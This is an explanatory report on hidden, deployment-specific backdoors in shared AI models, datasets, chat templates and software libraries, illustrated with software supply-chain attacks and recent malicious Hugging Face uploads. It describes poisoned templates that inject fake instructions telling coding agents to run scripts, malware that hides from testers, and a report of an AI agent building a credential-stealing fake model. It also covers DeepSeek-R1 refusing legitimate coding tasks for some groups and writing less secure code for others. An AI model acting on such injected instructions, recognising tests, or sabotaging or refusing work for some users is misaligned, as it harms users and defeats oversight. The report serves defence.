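# Hidden behaviour in shared AI models, datasets and tool libraries that appears in only one deployment

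## How shared AI components are built into products and where a hidden condition can sit

A backdoor in an AI component is a hidden rule that makes the component misbehave only when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. In much of the research, the trigger is something rare that an attacker puts into an input, such as an odd phrase in a message or a sticker on a road sign. But it can also be a feature of the component's surroundings, such as one organisation's instructions to the model, its tools, its software or its users. A component with this kind of trigger would misbehave for one customer but act normally for its publisher, outside testers and other customers.

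Few organisations make the AI they use. Most take models, datasets, configuration files and software libraries (upstream components) from other parties and build them into a deployment, a running service with its own instructions, data and users. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) were the first to treat this as a supply-chain problem and ask what a dishonest supplier could do.

### One assistant and its suppliers

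An invented hospital wants an assistant to summarise patient records, answer questions about local procedures and draft letters. Patient data may not leave the premises, so the hospital runs everything on its own server. Two real hospitals have built much the same system. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of the one at University Hospital Bonn, and *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel) describes those of the one at Saint-Luc in Brussels.

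Building an AI product begins with a base model. A developer, usually a large company, gathers an enormous body of text and trains a network to continue it. The result is a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Training from scratch is so expensive that almost everyone else downloads finished weights from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. Hugging Face runs the main one. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models there and found that 98,436 of them descend from 161 base models.

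A base model only continues text. To make it hold a conversation or handle medical vocabulary, someone has to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The original developer usually does the first round. Later rounds may come from a university, a start-up or an anonymous hub account, each starting from the previous round's weights. Most such chains are short, but the longest in that study ran to 40 generations. The hospital often won't be able to inspect the data these models were trained on. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025.

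The weights are now too big for the hospital's server, so someone compresses them, usually by quantization, which stores each number at lower precision. Bonn ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 this way on eight graphics processors, and Brussels runs Qwen3-235B in an eight-bit format. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave community members to produce the compressed files that people run. In data from Longpre and colleagues, three of these repackaging groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Suppose the hospital takes its file from one of them.

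The weights are packaged with a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation (the hospital's instructions, the doctor's question, any earlier replies) into one stream of text. The script marks who is speaking and follows the format used in training. It runs on every request, and whoever repackages the model can edit it.

The product also relies on software libraries. One loads the weights and answers requests. Others distribute traffic, search the hospital's documents, convert PDFs or connect the model to the patient-record system. Volunteers and companies publish these libraries through package registries, the software counterpart of model hubs, and each library depends on others. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects of the sort that production systems use. Tracing their dependencies gave 11,508 further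 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

The hospital supplies the rest: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), the choice of tools, the documents, the settings and the users. Bonn's compliance department made the same division in legal terms when it classed the hospital as a "deployer" rather than a "provider" under the EU's AI Act. In Brussels the software starts every prompt with the date, the hospital's location and the clinician's name and role, followed by data on the patient. This is sensible because context improves the answers, but it also gives every request features that tie it to this hospital and that are absent from a benchmark run in a laboratory elsewhere.

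### The condition, formally

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines a backdoor in a way that fits this setting. Let x be everything the model receives, including the deployed system prompt, the template's formatting and the user's message. Let V be a test on x that returns 0 or 1. A backdoored model behaves like a benign one when V(x) = 0 and produces the planted behaviour when V(x) = 1. Since no trained model follows a rule perfectly, the definition allows one error rate for the backdoor failing to fire when V(x) = 1 and another for it firing when V(x) = 0.

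Gu and colleagues had used the same kind of 0-or-1 function in 2017. In their setup, the buyer tests the delivered model on examples held back from training and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target. The tampered model must therefore reach that target too, which makes the backdoor hard to notice.

Kaneko's definition covers only models that compute V internally. The definition must be broader for a whole product, because a script or library can also carry out the test. In that case, x must include whatever that component can observe, such as file names, network addresses, the date and the list of connected tools.

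With that in place, the deployment-keyed case is easy to state. Write D for the requests and surroundings found in one deployment, and T for those found in tests and in everyone else's use. A backdoor is deployment-keyed when

Pr[V(x) = 1] ≈ 1 for x drawn from D, and Pr[V(x) = 1] ≈ 0 for x drawn from T.

D can also stand for a kind of deployment, such as all hospitals that use a certain records system. Either way, the planted behaviour occurs on nearly every request the target makes. Hospital staff will therefore see it constantly, but they have no period of normal behaviour to compare it with, so an assistant that leaves allergies out of every summary will just seem to handle allergies poorly.

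The first experiments had simpler triggers. Gu and colleagues trained a detector for US road signs on images that included some with a small sticker and a false label. One version averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the falsely labelled images, so it would have passed a routine check. It misread stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs about nine times in ten. To simulate an unsuspecting customer, they then retrained a backdoored US network to read Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while one retrained from a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had survived retraining, though weakened. Strengthening it before release lowered the triggered score to 45.1%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%, which a careful buyer might have noticed.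 These experiments show that a backdoor can pass down a supply chain, but they used small image classifiers with the trigger in the picture itself, so they don't show how well a backdoor that depends on the model's surroundings would do so.

### Four places for the condition

In the hospital's assistant, the condition could sit in the weights, the training data, a configuration file or template, or library code. These components differ most in whether anyone can read them. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artifacts, whose behaviour follows from logic that somebody wrote, from "trained" ones, whose behaviour comes from learned parameters.

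Model weights are the clearest example of a trained artifact. A person who opens the file finds billions of numbers, and no line among them corresponds to the hidden condition. The only ways to look for it are to run the model and watch what it does, or to analyse its internal activity with special tools. Researchers have studied such conditions in "sleeper agents", language models they deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue.

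Such a condition often starts in the training data. Poisoning means planting a backdoor by adding or altering training examples, and an honest developer who trains on a poisoned dataset will produce a backdoored model without knowing it. A person can read any single record, but there are far too many to read them all, one bad record may look harmless alone, and the dataset may not be public. After training, the condition is in the weights, which are all the hospital receives and which can't be read the way records can.

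A chat template is ordinary text with ordinary logic in it. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* points out that anyone can view a model's template on its page. Few people seem to do so, because they take it for formatting. Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can carry a working backdoor without any change to the model's weights, and that Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag it. By their count, the more than 1.8 million files that Hugging Face held in the most common compressed format in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which is few enough for people to read.

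Library code is also readable, at least where the source is public, and security teams have long experience with it, but nobody at the hospital will read 392 million lines. Code also has access to more than the model does, including the machine, the network and the files around it, so it can test directly for a particular setting. In 2018, code planted in the JavaScript library event-stream targeted a single bitcoin-wallet application. AI libraries have been tampered with too. Early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a traffic-sharing library that Brussels also uses, and the release stole cloud credentials from its users.

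### Recognising the target and recognising a test

Malware analysts have seen conditional behaviour for decades, and MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists it under two headings. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails* (2019) covers malware that checks for a value expected on the intended target and continues only if it finds a match. One listed program, DEADEYE, checks the disk's serial number, the machine's name or its network domain. A stricter form, environmental keying, derives a decryption key from the target's own values, so analysts without those values cannot read what the program would do. MITRE ATT&CK's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019) covers the reverse check, in which malware looks for signs of a sandbox, an isolated machine on which analysts run suspect files, and withholds its harmful behaviour if it finds them. Some versions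 of CozyCar exit when they detect a virtual machine.

In the notation above, sandbox recognition makes V true everywhere except in tests, while keying makes V true only at the target. To catch sandbox recognition, a tester has to remove whatever reveals the test, and then any realistic setting will do. Many customers would also complain, since the component would misbehave for most of them. To catch keying, the test has to contain the target's own features. Even a perfect imitation of a bank will not trigger a condition that looks for a hospital in Brussels, and no other customer will have cause to complain. A hospital that replays its real prompts on an obvious test bench could still miss a component that recognises test benches, so it would also need to remove the signs of a test.

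MITRE unusually advises defenders to leave the guardrail check alone, because it may spare bystanders, and to focus on stopping the tools earlier or detecting the malicious behaviour that follows.

### Accidents with the same appearance

Much AI behaviour depends on context without anyone having planned it. In the one-week pilot in Bonn, 22 radiologists reported no critical errors in six of ten tasks, including translation, but three of the 16 who had the model draft conclusions from findings reported at least one critical error. An adapter (a small add-on file from fine-tuning) may also malfunction when used with a different version of the base model from the one it was trained on, and a compressed model may make errors on inputs that need numerical precision. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that such systems keep running and return plausible answers, with no error message.

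Microsoft, introducing a scanner for backdoored models, warned that "malicious activities or benign failures" can both produce backdoor-like behaviour. Somebody chose the triggering condition only in the malicious case, and outputs alone seldom show whether that happened. Accidental failures tend to follow some difficulty in the task, whereas a planted condition can depend on something irrelevant to the task, such as the hospital's name. Medical advice that changes when only the name changes is suspicious, but models also learn odd associations from honest data. The distinction hardly matters to the patient, but it affects what the hospital does next, because an accident calls for a repair and a planted fault puts everything else from that supplier in doubt.

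### The checks available

A publisher or third party does broad pre-release testing before any particular deployment is known. This testing includes benchmark suites, adversarial prompts and attempts to provoke harmful output. In the notation above, it samples from T.

Downstream-specific evaluation draws its samples from D, using the deployer's own instructions, tools, data and settings. The Bonn pilot and a month-long trial with 28 physicians in Brussels were similar in form, but both were designed to test whether the assistant was useful and usable, and neither looked for planted behaviour. Official advice has begun to move towards this kind of evaluation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), supply-chain guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, gained material in March 2026 on testing that models behave as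 expected.

Provenance means verifiable records of who made a component, from what and by which steps. The simplest such record is a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand edition of that guidance, notes that a matching checksum shows that a dataset is the one its source published, but not whether it was changed before publication. People also neglect checksums. When Gu and colleagues examined a popular collection of 39 models in 2017, 22 entries had no checksum. One well-used model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

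Diffing compares a component with a reference version to find unexplained differences. It works line by line on templates and code. It is much harder on weights, because two untampered runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. Diffing, like any test for backdoors, needs a clean control, which is a component known to have no planted backdoor. Putting the control through the same procedure measures how often the test raises a false alarm.

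## Software attacks and a car that behaved differently in one setting

The best-documented cases of a component misbehaving in only one place come from ordinary software, where investigators could examine the planted code afterwards and see what triggered it. Three of them (event-stream, XZ Utils and SolarWinds) were attacks on suppliers, and AI products depend on the same kinds of libraries and updates. A fourth case, Volkswagen's diesel cars, worked the opposite way, because the cars detected the emissions test and behaved properly only during it.

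### A library that attacked one wallet

event-stream is a small JavaScript library for handling data that arrives piece by piece. Its author, Dominic Tarr, published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. By 2018 it had between 1.5 and 2 million downloads a week, and Tarr had lost interest in it. That summer a stranger using the name right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr handed over the right to publish new versions. Dominic Tarr (2018), in *statement on event-stream compromise*, explained that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package" and that sharing publishing rights with contributors had been normal since npm's early days.

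Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) used public records to trace the takeover, which happened in small steps. In 2015 somebody had asked whether event-stream would accept a function called flatmap, and Tarr had agreed to take a contribution. On 5 August 2018 an account under another name published a harmless package, flatmap-stream, that supplied the function. right9ctrl made innocuous changes to event-stream on 4 and 5 September, then on 9 September released version 3.3.6, which pulled in flatmap-stream. This version accepted any compatible later release of flatmap-stream, a common setting because it brings in bug fixes automatically. A week later right9ctrl removed flatmap-stream and published the result as version 4.0.0. The malicious code arrived only on 5 October, in a new release of flatmap-stream.

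This order hid the attack from reviewers. In September, they would have found only a harmless dependency in version 3.3.6, and by October event-stream's current code no longer included it. But package managers treat a change in a version's first number as a break in compatibility, so projects that had asked for 3.3.5 or any compatible version stayed on 3.3.6 and now received the dependency's malicious release.

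Reading flatmap-stream's public source on GitHub, where developers keep and discuss code, wouldn't have helped either. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an account from an industry body for open-source software, the extra code was only in the copy on npm, which did not require a package to match its public source. Comparing the two copies would have exposed the addition.

### Four conditions in a row

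*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) examines the malicious code stage by stage. The first stage ran in any program that loaded the library. It read the project's short npm description and tried to use it as a key to decrypt the next stage. Only the description of Copay, BitPay's open-source Bitcoin wallet, worked. On any other project, the decryption failed and the code stopped without an error message.

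MITRE calls this technique environmental keying, and it kept analysts from reading most of the attack even though they had the whole package. Snyk credits the GitHub user maths22 with finding the key. maths22 tried the descriptions of npm packages one after another until one worked, which was feasible because npm publishes them.

The second stage checked which build was under way and acted only when Copay's developers were producing a release for phones or desktop computers. It then inserted the third stage into another library that ships inside the app. It did nothing during the developers' internal test builds.

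The third stage therefore ran on wallet owners' devices. It checked that the wallet was connected to the live Bitcoin network rather than a test network, and looked for a balance above 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. If it found one, it sent the owner's private keys to a server in Malaysia. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) describes all the theft as depending on the balance check, but Arvanitis and colleagues read the code as sending account details whatever the balance, and private keys only above the threshold.

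In this attack, V(x), the test that decides whether a backdoor fires, required four conditions to hold together: the project was Copay, the build was a release, the network was live and the balance was large. The release build and the live network should worry a deployer most. A Copay developer who made a test build and moved play money over a test network would have seen nothing wrong, despite being at the right company and using the right app with the infected library.

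Snyk counted 8 million downloads of the malicious package, and 3,931 other packages depended on event-stream, but according to npm the code had no effect outside Copay's particular development setup. CNCF's figure of more than 12 million downloads is rougher. It appears to multiply event-stream's weekly total by about two months, which would include downloads of unaffected versions. Copay, the target, first said that no infected build had reached the public, and only later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 had carried the code. Arvanitis and colleagues report that the attack directly affected several users.

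### A warning from an unrelated tool

The discovery began with nodemon, a tool that restarts a program whenever its developer edits a file. nodemon depended on event-stream but had nothing to do with Bitcoin. On 29 October 2018, Jayden Seric reported in the bug report *Deprecation warning at start* that nodemon had begun to print a deprecation warning, a notice that some code relies on a function due for retirement. The warning appeared under the newest version of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

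Other users saw it too, and one posted a trace that pointed into flatmap-stream. The developer Ayrton Sparling followed the trace to strange code that looked like a disguised payload, and reported it on event-stream's page on 20 November. npm says it first learned of the problem on the morning of 26 November. It removed the package that day, 52 days after the malicious release.

The first stage used the outdated function when it attempted decryption. It had to make this attempt on every machine, because the code had no other way to detect whether it had reached Copay. The check for the target was therefore visible on every machine, although the theft was hidden from everyone except the target. Three weeks still passed between the bug report and the alarm, because a deprecation warning normally means routine maintenance. Snyk, which sells tools for checking dependencies, thought the package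 would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

A condition hidden in a model's weights is unlikely to be discovered this way. Library code has to run extra instructions to check its condition, and those instructions can be slow, out of date or faulty. A model does much the same arithmetic for each word it produces, whatever its weights contain.

### Which defences might have worked

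Arvanitis and colleagues thought that static analysis, a standard defence that examines code without running it, was unlikely to have caught the attack by itself, because the harmful parts were encrypted and looked like meaningless data. Developers also tend to run such tools on the development copy of a library, and the malicious code was only in the registry copy.

The paper gives dynamic analysis, which runs the code and observes its behaviour, an even lower chance of catching the attack. The attack's conditions would have failed on an analyst's machine, leaving no malicious behaviour to observe. Scanners that look for known vulnerabilities had no entry for the attack because it was new. Pinning, which fixes each dependency at an exact version, might have delayed the infection, but Copay's developers could still have updated by hand.

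The paper presents sandboxing, which limits what code can do, as more promising, provided that the limits apply to each library separately. A sandbox around the whole program might not have helped, because the operating system doesn't distinguish between libraries within a program. flatmap-stream only had to transform data from other code, so it didn't need to access files. A rule against file access would probably have stopped the second stage, and someone could have written that rule without knowing about Copay.

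Two less common techniques might have worked because the attack was so selective. Debloating removes code that never seems to run, so it might have deleted the planted code, which hardly ever ran. Regeneration feeds inputs to a library in a neutral environment, records the outputs and builds a new library that reproduces them. Hidden behaviour that never appears in that environment doesn't get copied. Arvanitis and colleagues call debloating a possible defence and regeneration a likely one. They argue this from the code and report no trial of either. One of them, Nikos Vasilakis, had earlier helped to develop both regeneration and library-level sandboxes. The case for the sandbox is the easiest to check, because it depends only on what the attack's second stage had to do.

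BitPay locked its wallet's dependencies so that they change only with a major new version, except for security patches, and restricted the internet addresses that the app can contact. The company said it usually has more than a month between an early test release and the public one, which gives reviewers time. That might not have been enough here, since Sparling raised the alarm 46 days after the malicious release. The address restriction looks stronger. Like the sandbox, it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the malicious code, because it stops the code from sending stolen keys to the thief.

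These defences suit a library with a narrow job. They also work for the libraries around an AI model and the tools a model may use, but much less well for what the model writes. If the hospital's assistant leaves allergies out of a summary, the harm comes through the assistant's written output, which is the one channel the hospital can't block.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a compression package found on most Linux systems. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan rose to maintainer, then put a backdoor into two releases in early 2024. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to remote machines.

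OpenSSH doesn't use XZ's compression library directly, but Debian and several other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) modify OpenSSH to report its status to the rest of the system, and that modification brings the library in. The danger existed only in this combination, so a developer testing either XZ or the original OpenSSH login server on its own would not have encountered it.

Andres Freund, the software developer who found the backdoor, reported further conditions in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The build process added the backdoor only on one common type of Linux machine with the usual tools, and only while producing an installation package in one of the two main formats. Freund suspected that the packaging requirement was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once installed, the backdoor became active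 when the login server ran as a normal background service, but not when someone started the server from an ordinary terminal session. It also seemed to detect some debugging tools. As with event-stream, one part appeared only in the release files, not in the public repository.

Later analysis showed that the backdoor would admit only someone with a particular secret key. In a test, the login server would have accepted and rejected passwords correctly.

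Freund noticed that logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using a surprising amount of processor time. A refused login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Ordinary testing had already picked up the backdoor before anyone understood it, since the first infected release caused crashes on some systems and errors in Valgrind, a program that checks how software uses memory. The attacker discussed these openly as bugs and put out "fixes" in the second release.

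Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, published the finding on 29 March 2024. By then, few distributions had included the infected versions outside their pre-release editions.

### SolarWinds

Many US government agencies used Orion, a network monitoring program made by SolarWinds. Attackers broke into the company's systems as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the attackers used to insert a backdoor into Orion while SolarWinds was building the program from source code, without alerting the company's developers.

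SolarWinds then signed the infected updates with its own certificate and posted them on its website. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signatures to between March and May 2020. The signatures were valid and correctly showed that the files came from SolarWinds. Package registries still have the same weakness. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026) describes malicious packages with valid signatures and build records.

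The backdoor avoided tests in several ways. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) found in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that it waited 12 to 14 days after installation, so a customer who tried out the update for a week would have seen normal behaviour. It paused whenever it found certain analysis programs running. It also stopped on any machine outside an organisation's managed network, and on networks whose names matched a built-in list that included several names suggesting laboratories or test systems. Eckels and colleagues suspected that the list covered SolarWinds' internal networks, which would have made the company's own testers among the people least likely to see the backdoor act.

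On the remaining machines, the backdoor sent the network's name to a server the attackers controlled and waited for a reply. FireEye believed the attackers picked their victims from these names. The attackers thus chose their targets after installation, and the file contained no list of targets for an analyst to recover. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, and that SolarWinds put the number subsequently hacked at fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

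FireEye, a security company, was another. In late November 2020 its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. FireEye later told Congress that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but this time an intruder had registered the phone. More than 100 employees investigated, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that they traced the intrusion to a SolarWinds server.

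By then the backdoor had gone unnoticed for seven months, which Eckels and colleagues attribute partly to its checks. FireEye, a company that investigates intrusions, found it because the attackers had used it to enter FireEye's own network and had then done something visible there. Nobody had caught it by testing the update.

### A car that recognised the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, behaved properly in only one setting, the emissions test. US regulators certified cars in a laboratory, where they ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency described engine software that checked whether the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the barometric pressure matched that test. The emission controls worked fully if they did; otherwise the software weakened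 the controls, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later said that some 11 million worldwide had such software.

The evidence came from road tests commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group that expected the cars to turn out clean. Engineers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments to measure emissions and drove them on ordinary American roads. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers in a Californian regulator's laboratory.

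The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most of the same routes. It served as a control, because faulty instruments or unreasonable routes should have made its results look bad too.

The measurements showed that emissions differed between the road and the laboratory, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and began a recall in December 2014 to update the software. Californian officials tested the updated cars the following May and still found high emissions on the road. In September 2015, 16 months after the road results came out, Volkswagen admitted that it had designed the cars to behave differently in laboratory tests. Regulators were by then withholding approval of its 2016 diesel models.

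Almost any normal drive would have exposed this design, but watching event-stream run in a hundred randomly chosen real projects would almost certainly have missed Copay.

### What known cases can show

These cases show that attackers will take the trouble to put narrowly targeted code into widely used components. The normal channels then delivered that code to thousands of organisations that it was never going to harm. The usual safeguards were weak, and no routine check before release identified the hidden condition in any of the four cases. The discoveries came instead from a stray warning, a half-second delay, an alert about a phone and a survey whose researchers expected clean cars.

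The known cases don't show how often this happens, because a case is reported only when somebody notices something. A backdoor that never produced a warning, a delay or a visible theft would leave the same public record as no backdoor at all. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably over-represent attacks with mistakes in them. The lack of other reports is not evidence that many more cases exist. To estimate a rate, someone would have to search large numbers of components that nobody had complained about.

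## What has been found on public model hubs and package registries

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher searched every public model repository on Hugging Face, most of which had never drawn a complaint. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious repositories among 3,273,389. Most of what this search and others have found would attack anyone who used it, and was in human-readable code or templates.

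### Five repositories out of 3.27 million

The scan, run for a project called Malspark, looked for chat templates that add instructions the user never sees, and for model files that contain something besides the model. Düzgün's tool checks for both without running anything. All five malicious repositories used GGUF, the compressed format people usually use to run models on their own machines. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the five are about one in 45,000.

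Two of the five came from one account and made up 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads that Hugging Face had recorded by 27 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account opened 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon. The other two came to hold working models and a dormant Windows remote access trojan (RAT), a program that lets an outsider control the machine. Their chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced both. From then on, the models opened every reply by asking the user to run a command that would start the trojan.

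Anyone who read the templates on 25 November would have approved them, and would have been right to do so. The late change also makes the download figure hard to interpret, because copies downloaded before the change contained the program but no instruction to start it. Even in later copies, nothing happened unless the user ran the command.

The remaining three repositories, from a second account, held identical copies of one small model, which the account advertised to people interested in security. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction that told coding agents (models that can run commands on a computer) to download and run a script. The model cannot run commands in an ordinary chat window, so someone who tried it there would have seen at most an odd reply. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign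 knows what it would have done.

Hugging Face had disabled all five by 28 November. By then, according to Faisal, the download count was 2,807, and a copy of one of the three agent-hijacking models was still available from Ollama, another public model library. Hugging Face counts downloads, not users, so fewer than 2,807 people may have been affected.

A similar search ten months earlier had found no poisoned templates. In *Trust at Inference Time*, written for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson examined templates from the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. Removing duplicates left about 50 distinct templates to inspect. Hodgkinson also compared the template shown on a model's page with the one inside its file, since a difference might mean that somebody was hiding something. The differences were matters of style or of compatibility with different software,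 and Hodgkinson called template poisoning "a plausible but currently unexploited risk". The two surveys don't conflict, because all five models that Düzgün found appeared in late November, after Hodgkinson's search.

### Models that ran code when loaded

Some shared models include code that runs when a user loads the model and gives permission. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of running such code and describes it as a critical security concern. Attackers exploited this practice repeatedly in 2026.

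JFrog, a software security company, caught one such attack on 24 November, the day it began. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's findings, a new account published a credential-stealing program disguised as a version of a small Llama model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had uploaded it and posted that machine's keys to Hugging Face. JFrog concluded with high confidence from the leaked data that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake model for an unidentified person.

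Five hours later the same account published a second fake, which contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The fake searched for settings that seem to belong to one particular model-serving system. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

A longer campaign had begun in September. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, a Russian news report on work by the company Pluto Security, describes 31 repositories that posed as small test versions of the Chinese model Qwen2. They installed software that used the victim's server to mine cryptocurrency. Hugging Face removed the first wave after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The most popular repository, which again contained no model, recorded 28,412 downloads. Hugging Face's automatic checks, supplied by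 Protect AI and JFrog, look for known malware and dangerous file formats, and they missed it. Pluto warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, and estimated that the attacker earned only about $5,000.

In May a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, showing more than 200,000 downloads. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), HiddenLayer traced the malware to a script that came with the model, and it warned in an earlier version of the report that the download count might be inflated. Other attackers use the hub mainly to advertise. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, describes pages that offer video game cheats and lead visitors to data-stealing software.

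### A hijacked library and a tool server that changed

LiteLLM, the library that the Brussels hospital uses, is far more widely used than any of these models, with 15 to 20 million installations a week. In March 2026 attackers obtained the project's publishing credentials through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. They then released versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords, keys and files from the machines that installed them. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

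PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload, according to its *Incident Report*. It blocked the malicious versions 72 minutes later, after hearing from 13 users in all. By then, downloads had passed 119,000. From the library's normal traffic, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

The report recommends pinning every package by version and checksum. It also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. Either measure would have kept the malicious LiteLLM releases off a machine.

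The second case involves a tool server, a small program that lets a model use an outside service such as email or a database. Most follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In September 2025 Koi Security reported a malicious tool server named postmark-mcp. SC Media quotes the company's technology chief as calling it the first seen in the real world. Someone had copied the official code of Postmark, an email delivery service, and published it on npm under the same name. Fifteen versions worked properly, and developers recommended the package to their colleagues. The next version, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that secretly copied every email to an outside address.

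Postmark's *Security Alert* explains that the company had never published its tool server on npm, so checking the publisher would have been enough to reject the package from the start. Tests of the first fifteen versions could not have found the fault, because it did not exist yet. BitPay's remedy of restricting the internet addresses that an app can contact would not have helped much either, since the stolen copies travelled through the same email service as the genuine messages. Comparing the package with the official code would have shown the extra line. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that by July 2026 the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets of this sort.

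OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the entry for postmark-mcp in a public vulnerability database, appeared nine days after the malicious version. The malicious code in LiteLLM lasted two and a half hours, and the code that event-stream delivered to a single wallet app lasted 52 days. Three cases can't establish a rule, and the packages differed greatly in popularity, but this order is what we would expect if malicious code is found sooner when more people can notice its effects. Cooldowns, which delay the installation of new releases, work because somebody else installs the bad release first and reports the problem, so they don't help against a release that misbehaves at only one hospital.

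### Less secure code for some customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) measured the effect of a condition in a model's weights. It found that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that the Bonn hospital runs, wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China.

The researchers took 50 programming tasks from ten areas of security and gave each to the model under 121 different system prompts. The plain prompt told the model it was a code-generating assistant. The others added a type of customer, such as a bank or a healthcare provider, or a location or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. Some added both. None of these additions was relevant to the task. Five attempts at each combination gave 30,250 responses per model. A second language model scored each response for security.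 It correctly classified code as vulnerable or not 91% of the time on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the two figures give 43%, or about eight percentage points. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the full task in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, without any filter from DeepSeek's app or website, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

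The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each system prompt, so the gap is about 20 pieces of code, and with 121 prompts some would stand out by chance. The prompt also introduced both Tibet and industrial control systems, and CrowdStrike gives no rate for industrial control systems elsewhere. Lawfare, in a commentary, could only assume that the missing comparison figures "were not as bad". The broader result is firmer, because CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and often found stronger effects in a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

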